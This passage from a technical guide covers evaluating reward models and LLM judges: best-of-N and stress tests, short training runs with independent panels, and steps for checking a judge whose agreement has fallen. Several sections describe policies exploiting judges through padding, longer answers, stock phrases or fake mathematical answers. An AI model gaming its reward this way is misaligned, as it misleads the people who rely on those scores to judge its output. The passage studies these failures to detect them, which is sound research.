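Two other projects support the one-against-many design. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* presents RewardMATH, which sets one correct solution against many wrong ones. Its scores correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench's correlated weakly. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to everyday requests. It covers 49 situations, such as translation and questions about self-harm, with 3,197 prompts from real users and answers from 14 models. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers arranged them both as pairs and as lists with one winner and several losers.

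The lists, which RMB calls a best-of-N test, were harder and separated the judges more:

| Judge | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 63.9% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5% | 36.5% |

RMB tested which format predicts usefulness by having reward models pick the best of five new answers and grading the picks on outside benchmarks. Scores on best-of-N lists generally predicted the results better than scores on pairs, and RewardBench scores predicted them poorly. RMB skipped reinforcement learning because it is slow and unstable, so the results show only that a best-of-N test predicts best-of-N use. The check also left out LLM judges.

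RMB's labels are imperfect too. People agreed with GPT-4's choice on about 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs they checked. Giving more weight to pairs on which two large models voted consistently did not improve the predictions. Among the top ten judges, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, so a judge with a good average may be weak at whichever of the two a developer needs.

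A pass/fail test ignores how far apart a judge's scores are, and that distance affects how fast a policy learns. RewardBench 2 by Malik and colleagues partly addresses this with questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge earns full credit only if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread of its scores among the right ones. The overall leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2 on these questions, while an LLM judge with a lower overall score reached 90.6.

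Wen and colleagues found that, with a fixed labelling budget, labelling more answers per prompt was more effective than adding prompts. A developer with a budget of 1,000 labels might therefore do better with 200 prompts and five answers each than with 500 prompts and two answers each.

### Pairs from the policy itself

Testing a judge on pairs of the policy's own answers shows whether it can tell apart the answers it will be given in use. Running the judge on these pairs takes no more compute than running it on fixed pairs, but someone has to label the new answers unless an answer key or unit tests can check them. Frick and colleagues keep these tests informative by discarding most prompts that the answering model gets right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time.

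In the experiments by Razin and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues, accuracy on the policy's own answers or training prompts predicted a judge's usefulness better than accuracy on a standard test set. The human vote experiment is less clear. Accuracy on ordinary human preference pairs predicted the votes best overall, perhaps because the votes also measured human preference. But accuracy on pairs of right and wrong answers from the same model was a better guide in one important case. OffsetBias agreed less with human preferences than Skywork and InternLM2-20B did, yet it produced a better-liked policy. It scored 64% on the same-model pairs, against 63% for InternLM2-20B and 61% for Skywork. This is weak evidence, because the leads are small and the three judges were chosen after the fact.

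Scores on this test also depend on how the judge is instructed. Claude 3.5 averaged 68% with one set of instructions and 59% with another, a bigger difference than that between most of the judges.

Even a recent sample can miss an exploit that is still rare. If the policy writes one kind of misleading answer in 1 of every 1,000 answers on average, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Training can later make such answers common.

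### Best-of-N

Best-of-N testing can expose a judge's rare errors by having it choose the best of N answers to each prompt. The test measures the quality of the answers the judge scores highest, so one overrated bad answer can displace many better ones. A common measure of how far the selected answers drift from the policy's usual ones is ln N − (N − 1)/N. This is 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,024, so using 16 times as many answers less than doubles the drift.

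The JETTS benchmark tests LLM judges in this way. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, had ten judges choose among ten answers from each of up to eight models, in mathematics, coding and following instructions. One of the ten was the greedy answer, which a model writes by always taking the most likely next token. A judge's helpfulness is the share of the possible improvement over that answer that it achieves:

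helpfulness = (judge's picks − greedy answers) / (best possible picks − greedy answers)

Suppose greedy answers are right 60% of the time, perfect selection would be right 80% of the time, and the judge's picks are right 64% of the time. The judge then gains 4 of the 20 possible percentage points, so its helpfulness is 0.2. A negative score means the developer would do better without the judge. JETTS also tests beam search, in which the judge chooses which unfinished answers to continue.

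| Judge | Choosing among finished answers | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Best ordinary reward model | 0.113 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | – | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

The two Skywork critics are only 4 points apart on RewardBench, but the larger one achieved more than four times as much in use. A developer who saw only the RewardBench scores might reasonably choose the smaller one because it is much cheaper to run. JETTS takes all ten answers from one model, whereas RewardBench pairs answers from different models, and those answers often differ in style as well as quality.

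The averages hide large differences between tasks. Most judges improved results on instruction following but made them worse on coding. On two mathematics sets, no judge reliably did better than choosing the most common final answer, which needs no judge. Small judges also tended to make much larger models' mathematics answers worse.

The format of the verdict affects how many judgments are needed and how reliable the results are. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 judgments, while rating each answer takes ten. But judges rating from 1 to 5 often gave several answers the same top score, and the results could range from very poor to nearly perfect depending on how the developer broke the ties.

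A judge that chooses well may still give poor advice, as with the critics described earlier. In JETTS, no judge's critiques led to revised answers that were better than both the greedy answer and the judge's own choice among ten answers.

#### When best-of-N points the wrong way

Best-of-N can mislead if the grader checks only part of what the judge should assess. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, found this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it should give a wrong step a low score even if the final answer is right. The team trained three such models, each on a different kind of step label. For the first kind, a language model completes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right answer.

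| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Accuracy of best-of-8 picks | Score for finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| An LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the three models in opposite orders. The last column shows the harmonic mean of each model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one.

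Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, and policies often reach the right one through faulty steps, especially on hard problems. A judge that correctly marks down such a solution can lose points. The team multiplied the step scores, which suits judges trained on human labels, whereas completion-trained judges do better when only the last step counts. So this way of combining scores does not explain why the judge trained on human labels came last.

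The three models' best-of-8 scores differ by at most one point, which could easily be noise, and all three are below the 66.2% that a simple majority vote scored. The 16-point range in the last column is much harder to dismiss as noise. Two larger Qwen models also had nearly the same best-of-8 scores, 69.3% for a process reward model and 68.9% for one that scores whole answers, although their scores for finding errors were 78.3 and 38.9.

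This doesn't show that finding errors is the better test for every job, because the Qwen team did not train policies with these models. If only the final answer matters, the model that ranks lower at finding errors may be just as useful. In JETTS's beam search, where the judge must assess individual steps, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process reward model did better than LLM judges ten times its size.

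### Stress tests with altered answers

A stress test changes an answer in a way that should not affect the verdict, or makes the answer clearly worse, and records whether the judge responds correctly. Most of these changes need no new labels. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) suspect that some of the progress on standard benchmarks is overfitting, so in *reWordBench* they systematically transform reward models' inputs.

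The best support for stress tests comes from Huang and colleagues' work on mathematics verifiers, where the checker that policies never fooled was also the one that almost never accepted fake answers. But the original checker accepted empty symbols nearly as often as the fine-tuned one did, and only the fine-tuned one was exploited in training. So a stress test can reveal a weakness without showing whether a given policy will exploit it.

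Some stress tests can be poor predictors of a judge's usefulness. RM-Bench checks whether a judge still recognises the right answer when the answer's style changes. Kim and colleagues' version of this design had an r² of only 0.41 with γ, about half that of the best designs that used answers from many models. Tests based on simple edits also cover only the tricks that their designers think of. Training a second policy to attack the judge, as Bukharin and colleagues did, finds others but takes much more computation.

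Developers can also test whether a judge's verdicts change when its instructions do. Zhang, Li and colleagues had LLM judges assess the same items under strict, neutral and permissive rules and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. Ratings were more consistent than true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings, and putting the verdict before the critique gave the most consistent verdicts in seven of eight. Both choices also led to better policies in most comparisons. The test needs no labels, but a judge that always answers "true" would be perfectly consistent, and two design choices are little evidence that consistency predicts usefulness.

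### A short training run with an independent panel

Unlike tests on stored answers, training a policy with the judge for a few hundred steps shows how fast the policy learns, which of the judge's errors it finds and whether the judge suits that policy. For example, Malik and colleagues found a mismatch between model families that appeared in PPO but not in best-of-N.

Mahmoud and colleagues' test is a good template. At each check, a panel of three models that took no part in the training graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. Each panel member agreed with human graders about as well as people agree with each other.

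A test run can be too short to reveal a problem with the judge. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved on HealthBench until step 200, so a 150-step test would have looked successful. The exploitation rate was an earlier warning sign, because it was much higher than with GPT-OSS-120B from the first measurement. But a low early rate doesn't rule out later exploitation, since a policy may take hundreds of steps to find an exploit, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

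A small policy may be enough for the test. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. All three policies belong to the same family, so the result may not hold for a very different model.

The panel needs three calls for every criterion in every answer, which quickly becomes expensive. The policy's own probabilities were a cheaper signal and correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score within each run. Answer length can be tracked without any model calls. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers. Lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, which also produced the better policy. In the same experiments, a higher RewardBench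 score did not necessarily lead to a better result, and weaknesses such as rewarding longer answers mattered more.

One run per judge is rarely enough. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' comparison of verdict formats, the standard deviation between runs reached 0.071 in one setting, more than twice the largest difference between formats. A panel of language models can also be fooled, as the gold judge was in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so people should read some of the highest-scoring answers.

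### Trials with people and live outcomes

If the aim is a policy that people prefer, a blind vote between policies, like the one Frick and colleagues held, tests for that directly. The vote requires a fully trained policy for each judge and many voters. If a policy wins 53% of comparisons, it takes about 1,100 votes to bring the 95% margin of error down to the three points between that result and an even split.

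Votes are a weaker test when users cannot easily check an answer. Someone who asks a medical question may prefer the more confident reply even if it is wrong, so such cases need expert judgment or evidence from later outcomes. For a monitor, the equivalent test is to compare outcomes with and without its warnings, because its own records are unreliable once people act on the warnings.

### What to do when a judge has just lost agreement

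Suppose a developer updates a judge, and the number of items on which it agrees with the labels in a 500-item test falls from 380 (76%) to 365 (73%). The steps below go from least to most effort, and the early ones are often enough.

1. Check that the fall exceeds noise. At 75% accuracy on 500 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or about 3.8 points either way. But that is the margin for one judge. For two judges on the same items, a paired test is better. Count the items that only the old judge got right (b) and those that only the new one got right (c), and divide b − c by √(b + c). If b is 40 and c is 25, the result is 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If b is 20 and c is 5, it is 3.0, although the fall is 15 items in both cases. A result below the threshold is good news, but only mildly. With 40 and 25, the true change could still be a fall of six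 points. A result well above it means the fall is real on this test, and the next step is to find out why. Make sure that the instructions and answer format are the same for both judges.

2. Re-label the disputed items blind, in the way described earlier. With 40 and 25, that means 65 items. It is good news if the new labels favour the new judge, and a split of at least 41 to 24 is outside the noise. It is bad news if the raters still side with the old judge.

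3. Sample from the current policy. Run both judges on, say, 2,000 new pairs, and pay for labels only where they disagree. If there are 200 such pairs, a split of 115 to 85 is just outside the noise. If the new judge wins here after losing on the old items, the test set is out of date and the fall is no reason to reject the judge. If it loses here too, the developer should go back to the old judge unless the next step shows that the old one makes more dangerous mistakes.

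4. Compare the kinds of error. List the bad answers that each judge accepts and the good ones it rejects, and look for features they share. Scattered rejections of good answers are fairly good news. Accepted bad answers with a common feature that the policy can learn to repeat, such as padding or a stock phrase, are bad news even if they are few. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited a criterion in 37.1% of its verdicts and wrongly rejected one in only 1.0%, so nearly all its errors were of the more dangerous kind. A quick stress test with empty and padded answers belongs in this step. So does a count of how often the judge gives every answer in a group the same score.

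5. Run a short training test. Train the same policy with each judge, with identical settings and at least three runs per judge, and have a panel that took no part in the training grade the results. Use an answer key or unit tests as well if they exist. If the new judge's policies win by more than the runs differ among themselves, keep the new judge despite its lower agreement. If the results are level, its lower agreement has done no visible harm, and cost or speed can decide. It is bad news if the judge's score keeps rising while the panel's stalls, or if answers grow steadily longer without getting better. The worst sign is a policy that the panel rates highly but human readers do not, because the panel has then been fooled too and only people or real outcomes can settle the question.

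The fifth step applies to judges that train policies. If a judge picks among finished answers, the developer should instead run a best-of-N test at the N they plan to use. If it ranks systems, the developer should compare its ranking with a human ranking of systems that are close in quality.
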